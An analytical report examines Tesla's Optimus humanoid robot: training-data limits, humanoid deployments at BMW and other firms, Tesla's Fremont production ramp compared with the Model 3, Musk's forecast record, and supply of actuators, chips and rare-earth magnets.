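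### Is there enough data?

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks robots are a very long way from having enough training data. In an August 2025 article in Science Robotics, he estimated the gap at 100,000 years, roughly the time a person would need to read all the text used to train a large language model. Reading ten trillion words at 240 words a minute, without stopping, would take almost 80,000 years.

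Goldberg does not expect the usual sources to fill the gap. Exact three-dimensional movements are hard to recover from ordinary video. Simulation has worked well for acrobatics but much less well for handling objects. Teleoperation yields only one hour of data for each hour a person works. He recommends using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell for one job, and letting them collect data while they earn money. His examples are Waymo's driverless cars and the parcel-sorting machines of Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded. Tesla built up its driving data the same way.

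Others reply that the data is growing fast and that robots need less of it than the comparison suggests. In November 2025 the start-up Generalist AI announced that it had 270,000 hours of recordings of real objects being handled, that it was adding 10,000 hours a week, and that its models were improving predictably as the data grew. That total is only 31 years, but hours of handling objects and hours of reading are not really comparable, because handling objects provides far more information per hour. A robot also doesn't have to learn everything from robot data if its network has already learned from text and images.

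Human video may turn out to be more useful than Goldberg expects. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Simar Kareer and colleagues found that a network trained on a narrow range of robot data gains little from video of people, but that the same video starts to help as the robot data becomes more varied. In their tests, the video nearly doubled performance in situations that appeared only in the human recordings. If that holds at a larger scale, video from Tesla's helmet cameras could become more useful as its robots get better.

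If 20,000 robots practised at the Academy for 20 hours a day, they would accumulate 100,000 years of experience in about six years, so the size of Goldberg's gap is not a decisive objection to Musk's plan. Variety seems a more serious problem. The tests in homes suggest that the number of different places in the data matters a great deal, and thousands of robots folding the same towels in one building would add little variety. Tesla would have to keep changing the objects, lighting and tasks, or send robots to work in many places before they are fully ready.

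The Norwegian-American company 1X has chosen the second option. It began taking orders for its household robot, Neo, in October 2025, at $20,000. For chores that Neo has not learned, customers can let a company employee see through its cameras and control it, which also gives 1X a demonstration from a real home. This may be the best answer so far to Patel's objection, although it depends on people being willing to let a stranger look around their homes.

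### What humanoids do at work

The most detailed public record of a humanoid in a factory comes from BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure AI's robot Figure 02 took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a fixture. An ordinary robot arm then welded them, Assembly Magazine reports. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that over 11 months the robots worked for more than 1,250 hours, loaded more than 90,000 parts and helped to build more than 30,000 cars. BMW Group gives the same totals but puts the period at ten months. The customer's confirmation lends the supplier's numbers some support, though both may come from the same logs.

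These totals equal 72 parts an hour, or one every 50 seconds. Both companies mention ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, but 1,250 hours is only 125 shifts, or about six months' work for one robot. The deployment started slowly. In February 2025, Figure AI's founder, Brett Adcock, said that a "fleet" of its robots was performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW, but a BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that until some time in March a single robot had been practising outside production hours. It then moved to live production, where it still worked alone and did the same limited job.

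Figure AI's robots had targets for speed, accuracy and how often a person had to step in. They were supposed to load the parts within 37 seconds and finish the whole cycle in 84 seconds, with 99% success in each shift. The totals suggest three parts per car. If one cycle supplied one car, 30,000 cars at the target speed would have taken 700 hours. The robots ran for 1,250 hours, so they must have spent a lot of time waiting for the line or working more slowly than planned. Even at 99% success, robots loading 72 parts an hour would misplace about seven in a ten-hour shift, and each could stop the line.

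The number of interventions matters as much as the speed, because a robot that needs someone standing beside it all day saves no labour. The totals do not include that number. Heise's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s* describes failures of a forearm circuit board that passed messages between the main computer and the wrist. Figure AI redesigned the connection so that the computer controls the wrist motors directly.

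BMW was satisfied enough to continue, and the newer Figure 03 started work at Spartanburg in June 2026, according to *BMW's New Robot Is Sorting Car Parts in South Carolina* (Boeriu, 2026). The robot does sequencing, or putting parts in the order the assembly line needs them. It takes components from containers, places them in a trolley and moves the trolley. In August, Ulrich Wieland, a BMW logistics executive, told The New York Times that "they're still slower than humans" but were developing quickly, as reported in Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

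Figure AI has reported higher speeds for a simpler job. In June 2025 it said that its robot took about four seconds to pick up a package and turn the label toward a scanner, and that it positioned the label correctly about 95% of the time. About one package in twenty would need a second try or a person's help.

Agility Robotics' two-legged robot, Digit, has been doing paid work for longer. Since June 2024 it has carried plastic totes at a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO. Agility announced in November 2025 that Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes there. Over about 17 months, that averages fewer than 300 per working day for the whole site, which one person could probably move in a few hours. The announcement shows that customers will pay for a humanoid that does one narrow job and that Digit has kept doing it for a long time, but it doesn't show high productivity.

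Michael Tam, an executive at the Chinese company UBTech, told the Financial Times in early 2026 that the company's Walker S2 robot was 30% to 50% as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and checking quality. He hoped it would reach 80% by 2027. His estimate of current productivity is more convincing than most because companies have little reason to understate what their own products can do.

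Other carmakers are at an earlier stage. Mercedes is testing robots from the Texan company Apptronik to sort and handle components, Carscoops reports. Hyundai said in January 2026 that Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot would start sequencing parts at its plant in Georgia in 2028 and move on to assembly around 2030. General Motors is testing robots with arms and hands but no legs. Its product chief, Sterling Anderson, said hands are useful in a factory but "it's not clear that legs are".

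Ben Armstrong, who directs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, told The New York Times that a humanoid can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". The record so far largely supports him. Simpler machines already exist for loading fixtures, moving boxes and sorting parts. The main argument for a human shape is that one robot could switch freely between jobs, but none of these deployments has shown that.

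### Can any humanoid do general work?

Musk largely agrees about today's robots. On 22 July 2026 he told analysts that no existing humanoid "is actually able to do generalized tasks", according to PYMNTS's *Tesla Says Optimus Is the First Robot That Learns by Watching* (2026). By generalized tasks he meant doing whatever someone asks, or copying a task from a video, without programming. He said the impressive demonstrations online were "pre-programmed or remote controlled", and that Optimus would be the first to do better.

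His main point fits the evidence. The robots that do paid work each have a narrow job, and the ones that handle unfamiliar objects still fail too often for a factory. But he exaggerated about the demonstrations. In Nvidia's tests, the robot chose its own movements from the camera images and the instruction, without preprogrammed movements or a person steering it, and it chose correctly about three times out of four.

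Tesla has not shown that Optimus is ahead, either. Musk guessed that in the future it could do 10% to 20% of the human work at a Gigafactory. On the October call, he admitted that the robot's AI architecture still needed a lot of work, according to 易. He also promised a video, within a month or two, of Optimus doing tasks that nobody had programmed.

A video can show that a robot succeeded once. Tesla's evidence would be more convincing if the company let outsiders choose the tasks and the building, and published every attempt, including failures and times when a person had to help.

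## What does it take to build a million robots a year?

Tesla designed its first large Optimus line, in Fremont, California, to make a million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week. If the line ran 120 hours a week, it would have to finish a robot every 22 seconds.

A million robots a year is not much for a carmaker by weight. Musk says Optimus weighs 70 kilograms, so a million of them would weigh about as much as the cars Tesla builds in a week. Tesla (2026) reports making 464,391 vehicles in the third quarter of the year. The assembly work looks manageable too. If one robot took ten hours to assemble, building 20,000 a week would take 200,000 hours, or 5,000 people working 40-hour weeks.

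The parts are the harder problem. Each robot has roughly 78 motors, so Tesla would need more than 1.5 million motors a week, about a million of them small enough for the hands. Each motor also needs matching gears and electronics.

### Why output starts slowly

A new factory's output usually follows an S-curve. It stays low for months, climbs steeply, then levels off as the line approaches its planned speed. On Tesla's July 2026 earnings call, Musk warned that the first part of the curve would be "quite flat and long" for Optimus. He said the difficulty of increasing production is proportional to how many of the parts are new. When Tesla started making electric cars, it could buy wheels, mirrors and windscreens from companies that already made them, but nobody was making parts for Optimus.

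In April, Musk said the robot had about 10,000 unique items and that production would move "as fast as the least lucky, lowest, dumbest part", according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). If Tesla can get enough of 9,999 items for 20,000 robots a week, but enough of the last item for only 300, it can finish only 300 robots a week. The rest pile up half built, as the robots without hands did in 2025.

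Even very reliable suppliers would not remove the problem. Suppose each of the 10,000 items has only one chance in 10,000 of running out in a given week, and that the shortages are independent. The chance of a week with no shortages is then 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37%. Factories keep spare stock to get through shortages, but stocked parts can become obsolete while engineers are still changing the design.

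This also explains why the curve turns upward. At first, fixing one bottleneck helps little because the next one limits output almost as much. Once engineers have fixed most of them, each further fix speeds up the whole factory. A late design change can set one part, and therefore the whole robot, back to the beginning. Moulds and dies, for example, produce parts quickly and cheaply, but each takes weeks or months to make and can produce only one shape.

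### How long the Model 3 took

Tesla's best-known production ramp was for the Model 3, its first car for the mass market. Production began in July 2017, and Musk wanted 5,000 cars a week by that December. He called the effort to get there "production hell", as Fortune (2026) recalls. The quarterly totals Tesla published at the time trace an S-curve:

| Quarter | Model 3s built | Average per week | Growth on previous quarter |
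|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2017 | 260 | 20 | – |
| October–December 2017 | 2,425 | 187 | 9.3 times |
| January–March 2018 | 9,766 | 751 | 4.0 times |
| April–June 2018 | 28,578 | 2,198 | 2.9 times |
| July–September 2018 | 53,239 | 4,095 | 1.9 times |
| October–December 2018 | 61,394 | 4,723 | 1.2 times |

Tesla first made 5,000 Model 3s in a week at the end of June 2018, six months late. One of the worst early bottlenecks was at the Nevada plant that put battery cells into modules, far from the assembly line in Fremont. Tesla had to redo work there that it had left to a contractor. It had also automated too much at Fremont. Musk admitted in April 2018 that this had been his mistake, and wrote, "Humans are underrated." Tesla tore out a network of conveyors that did not work properly and set up an extra assembly line in a tent, staffed largely by people.

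Unlike Optimus, the Model 3 was a familiar kind of product, with a settled design and hundreds of thousands of customers who had paid a deposit. But Tesla now has years of experience with fast production lines, and a robot is much smaller and lighter than a car. It still seems reasonable to treat the Model 3's twelve months as a best case for Optimus.

### From Model S to Optimus in Fremont

In January 2026 Tesla announced that it would stop making its two oldest models, the Model S and Model X, and turn their lines into an Optimus factory, according to MarketBeat (2026). Tesla gave up little car production. The production table in its *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) implies that about 54,000 of the 1.65 million vehicles it built in 2025 were models other than the Model 3 and Model Y, and those 54,000 include Cybertrucks.

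On the April call, Musk said Tesla was already dismantling the sections that made basic parts and would take apart final assembly after the last cars came through in early May. Workers would then install the new line, connect its power and communications, and test the machines. He said that completing the conversion in four months would be "insanely fast", and he expected production to start in late July or August. The dismantling reportedly took 46 days. Lambert reports that Tesla moved workers and engineers from the old lines to the robot, along with dozens more from the Model Y.

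Accounts differ on when production began. Some put it in July or August, but on 22 July Musk said only that Tesla would start "soon". The accounts may differ partly because they define production differently. The Information reported that Tesla was making a few dozen robots a week in test batches in the second quarter, and several hundred a week in August.

Tesla announced the start of Optimus production in its quarterly report of 21 October. It said the robots from its Fremont line were the first it had built to production quality, and that the manufacturing process was good enough for a commercial product, though both the process and the hardware would keep changing. EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026) reports that Tesla called this stage "Early Ramp". Tesla did not say how many robots it had made, and 易 notes that it left the Optimus entry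 in its capacity table blank. Its April report had given expected capacities for battery plants at the same stage, so it could have given one for Optimus.

On the call that day, Musk said the "vast majority" of the line was in place, but that reaching a million a year would take "a year, maybe longer", according to Owens (2026), in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*. The machines' capacity is therefore a poor guide to how many robots are built. The only detailed output figures come from The Information's unnamed sources, who also said that managers were aiming for more than 1,000 robots a week by the end of 2026.

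If Tesla hits that target, it will then have to double its output about every 12 weeks throughout 2027 to reach 20,000 a week by the end of the year. Model 3 output doubled about every nine weeks between late 2017 and the summer of 2018. Musk's date is therefore possible, but it leaves little time to fix problems with parts.

Tesla may also have little reason to go that fast. It uses most of the robots it now makes for testing, training and data collection, and Lambert reports that the ones in its factories do pre-programmed tasks in supervised areas. The Optimus Academy needs 10,000 to 20,000 robots, which Fremont would make in a week at full speed. Musk expects no deliveries to other companies until around the end of 2027, and 易 reports that he told investors not to expect large sales that year. Unless the software improves quickly, Tesla would run out of uses for the robots well before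 it reached a million a year.

### A second plant in Texas

Tesla is building its second Optimus factory next to its Gigafactory near Austin. It plans a long-term capacity of ten million robots a year there, or about one every three seconds, day and night. That is more than five times the number of cars Tesla makes in a year.

Musk said in April that the plant would probably start production around the summer of 2027. It is supposed to make the fourth version of the robot, according to *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), StatementDog's transcript and Chinese summary of the July earnings call. *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (Zhou, 2026) describes drone footage from September that shows most of the steel frame standing and concrete being poured for several floors. The site was bare ground in late March.

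The factory's steel frame does not depend on the details of the robot, but the machines inside it do. Tesla would normally choose those machines after learning from the Fremont line what is hard to make. If the Texas factory starts in the summer of 2027, Tesla will still be trying to make version 3 reliable enough to sell. It would then have to either settle the design of version 4 before learning those lessons or install machines it may have to replace. A delay at Fremont is therefore likely to delay Texas too.

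### Musk's forecasts and what happened

Musk has been unusually careful about Optimus in 2026. Theo Wayt of The Information noticed the change on the April call, where Musk said he needed to "inject some reality into the situation" (Wayt, in *Elon Musk Strikes Unusually Cautious Tone on Tesla Call*). Electrek reports that he refused to give any production target for the year. His earlier forecasts were much bolder:

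| Milestone | Forecast | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robots built in 2025 | About 10,000 (January 2025), then 5,000 (March 2025) | A few hundred by mid-year, and none doing useful work in January 2026 |
| Robots built in 2026 | About 50,000 (March 2025) | No official count; probably well under 20,000 |
| Unveiling of version 3 | February or March 2026 (October 2025), then mid-2026 (April 2026) | Still to come |
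| Start of production | "Low production" in 2025 (July 2024), then late July or August 2026 (April 2026) | Announced on 21 October 2026 |
| Deliveries to outside companies | 2026, "hopefully" (July 2024) | Now expected around the end of 2027 |
| A million robots a year | A line of that size by the end of 2026 (October 2025) | Most of the line installed; full rate at least a year away |

The estimate for 2026 is generous to Tesla, which was making several hundred robots a week. Even at 1,000 a week from the beginning of August, it would have made only about 22,000 by the end of December.

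Two of the forecasts come from Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). Musk said then that version 3 would look so real "you'll need to poke it". In April he explained the delay by saying that competitors study every Tesla video frame by frame and copy what they see, so it was better to wait until production was close. That reason was sensible at the time, but production has now started and Tesla still hasn't unveiled version 3. 中财网's *马斯克承认Optimus V3延期8个月 明年Q4才能规模化量产* (2026) puts the delay at eight months and says that Musk gave no new date at the shareholder meeting on 3 December.

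The early December headlines about robots "at scale" by late 2027 also came from that meeting. Hale (2026) points out in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* that Musk had already given this timeframe in October, and that he did not say how many robots "at scale" meant. It could mean a few thousand a week or 20,000. According to Modern Robotics, he did not promise that Fremont would reach a million a year in 2027.

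Reports of the meeting differ on when people will be able to have an Optimus at home. According to Modern Robotics, Musk said robots could reach homes in roughly a year, while 中财网 reports that he tells friends they will probably have to wait about a year to buy one. Neither report gives a firm date, and Tesla has not opened orders or set a price.

Musk also said mass production is at least ten times as hard as designing the robot. Modern Robotics reports that when someone at the meeting raised the enormous number of precision gears a million robots would need, he said Tesla was working out its own ways to make them, but he did not name any suppliers.

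Musk's forecasts get more accurate as the date approaches. In January 2025 he was wrong by a factor of at least ten about the number of robots Tesla would make that year. In April 2026 his forecast for the start of production was only about two months too early, according to Tesla's own date. His current forecasts are for about a year ahead. Forecasts he made that far ahead in October 2025 have slipped by most of a year or more, so deliveries to outside customers seem more likely in 2028 than in 2027, and production of a million robots a year will probably come later still.

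### Other American factories

No other American company has announced a plan for humanoids on this scale. In March 2025, Figure AI announced BotQ, a factory in California, and said its first line could make up to 12,000 robots a year. That is about 230 a week, fewer than Tesla was reportedly making by August 2026. Figure AI also redesigned its robot to suit the factory. Many of Figure 02's parts were cut individually from metal, but for Figure 03 the company switched mostly to casting, moulding and stamping, which save money only when parts are made in large numbers.

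Agility Robotics said in 2023 that its plant in Salem, Oregon, would eventually be able to make 10,000 Digit robots a year, but production has been far lower. The research firm Omdia estimated that Agility, Figure AI and Tesla each shipped only about 150 humanoids in 2025. For Agility, that would be about 1.5% of its announced capacity. Tesla built more robots than it shipped, because many were unfinished or stayed in its laboratories.

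Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, plans an American factory that can make 30,000 robots a year by 2028. In January 2026 Boston Dynamics said it had already committed all of that year's Atlas robots to Hyundai and Google DeepMind. Hyundai is tying production to the work it expects the robot to do, so it is less likely than Tesla to build large numbers of robots that nobody can use, but it will also learn about mass production later.

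In February 2025, Apptronik agreed to have Jabil, a contract manufacturer with factories around the world, make its Apollo robot, rather than first building a large plant of its own. Jabil already knows how to buy parts and run production lines, so Apptronik avoids some startup costs, but the arrangement does not help with parts that nobody makes yet.

1X makes its household robot, Neo, partly in Hayward, California, near Tesla's Fremont plant. In December 2025, 1X agreed to offer up to 10,000 robots to companies owned by the Swedish investment firm EQT between 2026 and 2030. The agreement does not oblige anyone to buy that many. At full speed, Tesla's plant would make 10,000 robots in three and a half days.

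Figure AI, Agility and Hyundai have announced a combined plant capacity of 52,000 robots a year, about 5% of what Tesla designed its Fremont line to make. These companies probably planned for the number of robots they thought they could sell, though they may be too timid. Chinese companies already make more humanoids than American companies do.

### Why Tesla makes so many parts itself

For most of Optimus's parts, Tesla can either find a company willing to develop them or make them in its own plants. Musk told investors in July that Tesla makes "a tremendous amount" itself. According to the summary on StatementDog, Tesla does this when it cannot find a suitable partner, and it plans to make more of the parts itself for the fourth version, including some of the circuit boards.

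A supplier has good reasons to hesitate. Suppose a gear maker buys machines that can supply 20,000 robots a week. If Tesla spends a year making 500 a week, more than 97% of that capacity sits idle. If Tesla then redesigns the robot's hand, the machines may no longer suit it. The supplier will refuse, charge a high price for the risk, or wait for orders. Tesla cannot reach high volume while its suppliers wait, so it pays for some of the machines itself.

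Making a part in-house also speeds up changes. An engineer who finds a weak gear can try a new shape the same week, without renegotiating a contract. This matters most now, while Tesla is still changing the hand and several of the custom gears.

But when Tesla makes parts itself, it also takes on the supplier's problems. It has to learn to make gears, motors and circuit boards as cheaply as companies that do nothing else, and each of these has its own S-curve. It also has to pay for machines that sit idle. Taking on this work can still be worthwhile. With the Model 3, Tesla fixed the battery bottleneck only after taking the work over from its contractor.

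Tesla still depends on other companies for many parts. According to Lambert, The Information reported in September that some suppliers could not maintain quality as volumes rose, and that some parts did not line up on the assembly line. Workers can file or replace a part that does not fit when the factory builds several hundred robots a week, but not when it builds one every 22 seconds.

### Would chips limit the number of robots?

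Each Optimus needs an onboard computer to run its neural network. Tesla designs the chips, and companies such as Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC make them. Lambert reports that Tesla plans to put its next chip, AI5, into the robot around April 2027. Musk said at the December meeting that AI5 should reach volume production around the second quarter of 2027. A delay of a few months in the chip would therefore also delay the robot that Tesla wants to sell.

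Musk expects chip supply to become a larger problem later. He told investors in July that without the Terafab, a giant chip factory Tesla is planning with his rocket company SpaceX, "we simply won't have enough AI chips" to scale up Optimus. The factory would make processors and memory and package them, connecting the finished chips to each other and to external circuitry. These steps usually happen in different factories, often in different countries.

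Tesla is starting with a smaller research plant in Austin. The plant will also make masks, the stencils that carry a chip's pattern, so that engineers can design, make, test and correct a chip in one building. Modern Robotics reports that Tesla expects to start setting up machinery in the first half of 2027 and to reach volume production in late 2028. On the October call, Musk said the Terafab would cost tens of billions of dollars, and more than $100 billion in the long run, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉Q3财报电话会* (2026). Tesla's total capital spending for 2026 is about $20 billion.

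A rough calculation suggests that the first million robots a year would not need the Terafab. Musk's description of the current car computer implies two main chips in each car. At its current rate of about 1.9 million cars a year, Tesla already gets about 3.7 million of these chips annually from outside suppliers. A million robots with two chips each would need another 2 million. AI5 is more advanced and harder to make, but 2 million chips is a normal order for companies the size of Samsung and TSMC.

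Ten million robots a year would need 20 million chips, more than five times what Tesla's cars use. Optimus would also have to compete for them, because Tesla intends to use AI5 in data centres too and the rest of the AI industry wants the same factories and memory. The shortage has already begun to affect Tesla's cars. Its finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said on the July call that the supply of electronic components and batteries would limit how many it could make. Musk is probably right that chips could hold back the Texas plant, although buying more from existing manufacturers would be a cheaper solution if they are willing to expand.

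The Terafab would also have its own S-curve. A chip goes through hundreds of steps, and a speck of dust at any of them can ruin it, so new plants often throw away a large share of their early chips. Experienced manufacturers commonly take years to go from an empty site to good output, and Tesla has never run a chip factory. If both plants stay on schedule, the Texas robot plant will have run on other companies' chips for more than a year by the time the Terafab reaches volume production in late 2028.

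## Where do the parts come from, and can America make them?

Tesla designs nearly all of Optimus's parts itself, but a custom actuator still contains gears, bearings, screws and magnets, and most of the companies that know how to make these are in Asia or Europe.

A robot's bill of materials is the total cost of its parts, before assembly, research and profit. In McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, the consulting firm divides the bill for a typical humanoid roughly like this:

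| Part | Share of the bill | What it does | Some leading makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuators | 40–60% | Move the joints | Harmonic Drive and Nabtesco (Japan) and Leaderdrive (China) for gears; SKF (Sweden) for screws |
| Sensors | 10–20% | Provide images and measure force and balance | ATI Industrial Automation (US) and OnRobot (Denmark) for force sensors |
| Computer and controls | 10–15% | Run the neural network and coordinate the motors | Nvidia (US); Tesla designs its own |
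| Frame | 5–10% | Holds the robot together | Many makers of car and machine parts |
| Battery | 5–10% | Supplies the power | CATL (China), LG Energy Solution and Samsung SDI (South Korea), Panasonic (Japan) |

Wiring, cooling and other small items make up the rest.

The battery is one of the easiest parts to get. The 2022 Optimus had a 2.3 kilowatt-hour battery, about a thirtieth the capacity of a Tesla Model Y's. If version 3 needs a similar amount, a million robots would use as many battery cells as about 30,000 cars, which Tesla builds in less than a week. Cameras are cheap and plentiful because phones and cars use so many of them.

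Force sensors are harder to get. The most useful kind, which usually sits in the wrist or ankle, measures how hard something pushes in three directions and twists around three axes. A technician has to calibrate each one by applying known forces to it. McKinsey notes that sensor makers have automated little of this work, and that there is little demand for such sensors in cars or phones.

### Gears, screws and motors

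As in the hand, something has to slow each motor down and multiply its torque. In a rotating joint, such as a shoulder, a compact set of gears called a reducer does this. Many humanoids use a strain-wave reducer, also called a harmonic drive. The motor turns an oval plug inside a thin, flexible steel cup with teeth around the outside. The plug stretches the cup so that its teeth mesh with a rigid outer ring at two opposite points. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, each turn of the motor moves the cup by only two teeth, or a hundredth of a turn. The joint moves 100 times more slowly than the motor, with almost 100 times the torque and hardly any play between the teeth. The cup bends twice on every turn of the motor, so it needs very good steel and precise machining.

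Other joints, such as the knee, can use a linear actuator, which pushes and pulls on a lever. The actuator often contains a planetary roller screw, which resembles a nut and bolt with a ring of small threaded rollers between them. The rollers roll instead of sliding, so the screw wastes little energy. They also spread the load over many points of contact, which helps the screw withstand the shock of each footstep.

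McKinsey considers roller screws an even greater risk to supply than reducers, because few companies make them, orders take a long time to fill and substitutes are limited. If half of Optimus's 28 body actuators are linear, a million robots a year would need 14 million of these screws. If a machine takes half an hour to grind each one, Tesla or its suppliers would need about 1,200 grinding machines, each running 6,000 hours a year, not counting the machines needed to make the rollers.

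America could make both parts. The American engineer Walton Musser invented the strain-wave gear in the 1950s, and Harmonic Drive has a plant in Massachusetts. Making the parts in volume is harder, because each new production line needs special tools and measuring equipment, and customers test the gears for a long time before relying on them. Robot makers cannot promise orders large enough to justify these lines while their robots cost so much.

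Motors are easier, because carmakers and factories already buy them in huge numbers. But the strongest small motors contain rare-earth magnets, and nearly all of those come from China.

### What the parts cost without China

The best-known estimate of the cost of avoiding Chinese parts comes from the bank Morgan Stanley. According to *Humanoid Buy #2*, by the investment writer Trader Joe (2026), the bank estimated that the parts for one humanoid in 2025 cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and nearly $130,000 without them. Other accounts put the higher figure at $131,000. *Humanoids* (2025), Morgan Stanley's public summary of its research, gives neither of Trader Joe's figures but notes that America has few alternative suppliers of screws, reducers, motors and batteries.

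The difference is about $84,000 a robot. At a million robots a year, it would total $84 billion, more than three times Tesla's total capital spending in 2026. But these prices reflect a time when Western suppliers made such parts in small batches, and larger orders would reduce the difference. Some difference would probably remain, because Chinese suppliers already make motors, bearings, magnets and power electronics for the world's largest electric-car industry.

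Newer estimates vary widely. McKinsey puts the current bill at $30,000 to $150,000 and mentions $20,000 as a common long-term target. *Understanding the Costs Behind Tesla's Humanoid Robot Optimus* (Miller, 2026) reports an estimate of about $55,000 for the second version of Optimus, including $21,000 for the legs and related hardware and $9,500 for the hands.

If the second version of Optimus kept the six motors per hand of the 2022 model, its hands cost about $800 per motor. At that rate, the 50 hand motors in version 3 would cost $40,000, twice the long-term target for the whole robot. Smaller motors should be cheaper, and Tesla will save money by making them in large numbers, but to meet that target it has to cut the cost per motor by far more than half.

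Small Chinese robots are already much cheaper. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Unitree earns a 67% gross margin on its G1 humanoid, which sells for $27,300. At that margin, each robot would cost about $9,000 to make. The G1 is about the height of a child and cannot do the heavy work Musk wants from Optimus, so the comparison is rough, but it shows how cheap motors and reducers can become when a company buys them from nearby suppliers.

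### A magnet's journey from ore to motor

Rare earths are 17 metals that are fairly common in the Earth's crust but seldom concentrated enough to be worth mining. One of them, neodymium, makes very strong permanent magnets when combined with iron and boron. Ordinary ferrite magnets, which are mostly iron oxide, store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy in the same volume. A bigger motor with weaker magnets can fit in a car, but not in a robot's forearm that has to hold 25 motors.

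A magnet typically goes through six stages:

1. Miners crush the ore and concentrate the minerals that contain rare earths.
2. A refinery dissolves the concentrate and separates the elements. They are so alike chemically that the liquid may have to pass through hundreds of tanks, each of which improves the separation slightly.
3. Another plant turns the separated oxides into metal, usually by passing an electric current through a molten salt.
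4. Workers melt the neodymium with iron and boron, then grind the alloy into a powder with grains a few thousandths of a millimetre across.
5. A press squeezes the powder in a magnetic field that lines up the grains, and a furnace fuses them into a solid block.
6. Machines cut the block to shape, coat it against rust and magnetise it. A motor maker then fixes the magnets to the part of the motor that spins.

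Magnets lose strength as they heat up, and the small motors in a robot's hand get hot. Manufacturers often add a little dysprosium or terbium, two of the scarcer "heavy" rare earths, to help the magnets withstand the heat.

China's share of rare-earth magnet production rises at each stage. In 2024 it mined 60% of the rare earths used in magnets, refined 91% of them and made 94% of the finished magnets, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). In 2005 it made only about 50% of the magnets.

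Musk told Patel that America mines rare-earth ore and sends it by train and ship to China, where companies refine it, put it into magnets and motor assemblies, and send those back. "So the thing we're really missing is a lot of ore refining in America," he concluded.

This describes 2024 well but 2025 less well. *Rare Earths*, the US Geological Survey's annual summary (Johnston, 2026), estimates that the United States mined 45,500 tonnes in 2024, measured as rare-earth oxide, and exported 37,500 tonnes of ore and compounds. In 2025 it mined 51,000 tonnes and exported 14,000. American plants made about 8,900 tonnes of compounds and metals that year, 11 times as much as in 2023. That is still about a sixth of what the country mined, so Musk was right that refining is a weakness.

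He left out magnet-making, which the IEA considers the main bottleneck outside China, along with turning oxides into metal. A country that refined all its own ore but made no magnets would still have to send the oxides abroad.

Musk also told Patel that China refines about twice as much ore as the rest of the world combined, and 98% of the world's gallium. Both figures are close to official ones. According to an IEA statement reposted by Electric Energy Online (2026), China is the largest refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70%, or 2.3 times the rest of the world's. But China's share varies widely by mineral. It has about half the world's copper-smelting capacity, and Indonesia is the largest refiner of nickel, according to the IEA.

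Musk's figure for gallium matches the 2023 figure in USGS's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (2026). *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026) gives a more recent figure of 99% for China's share. The United States has not produced gallium from ore since 1987. Musk mentioned gallium because of solar cells, but it also goes into chips, including some that control electric motors.

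### The export controls and Optimus

In April 2025 China began requiring exporters to get a licence for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets containing them. Exports fell sharply in April and May. The IEA reports that some carmakers cut production or briefly closed plants before Chinese officials granted more licences.

The controls affected Optimus almost at once. Musk told analysts that month that Tesla had used permanent magnets to keep the robot's arm motors small, and that it now needed Chinese licences for them. China wanted an assurance that the magnets would not be used for military purposes. Fortune's *Elon Musk says Tesla will have ‘thousands’ of Optimus robots* covers the call. The controls probably delayed some robots, but trouble with the hands explains much more of Tesla's shortfall in 2025.

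In October 2025 China announced much broader controls. They added five more rare earths and covered products made in other countries with Chinese rare earths or technology. Under that rule, Tesla might need China's permission to import a motor from Japan or Taiwan if the magnets inside came from China. China suspended these controls for a year after trade talks with Washington.

AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension ran out, China extended it by two months, to 10 January 2027. Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) adds that the extension also covers lithium battery technology and industrial diamonds, which factories use to grind and cut hard materials such as magnets. *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control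 on strategic metals* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that China has also suspended its ban on selling gallium to the United States until 27 January, except for military users.

The April 2025 controls are still in force, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out. They matter more to Tesla for now because they cover the metals that protect magnets from heat. Johnston reports that China has begun giving selected exporters general licences, which should reduce delays. But Tesla cannot plan a factory for a million robots around a two-month extension and licences that China can withdraw.

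### How many magnets would a million robots need?

An advanced humanoid contains about 4 kilograms of neodymium magnets, according to Adamas Intelligence's *Humanoid robotics sector accelerates on multiple commercialization fronts in March*. The price-reporting agency Argus gives industry estimates of 3.5 to 4 kilograms. Adamas Intelligence's *Tesla could capture half the humanoid robot market in the US* forecast that America would build 36,700 robots in 2027 and that they would need 100 to 150 tonnes of magnets, or 2.7 to 4.1 kilograms each.

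If each robot uses 4 kilograms of magnets, making a million robots a year would take 4,000 tonnes. These magnets are about 30% rare earth by weight, so they would contain about 1,200 tonnes of rare-earth metal, which takes roughly 1,400 tonnes of oxide to make.

America already mines enough neodymium and praseodymium, a close relative, for the robots. The two metals make up about 16% of the rare earth in the ore from Mountain Pass, California, the country's main mine. At that share, 51,000 tonnes of output contains about 8,000 tonnes of them, more than five times what the robots would need, though factories lose some material during production.

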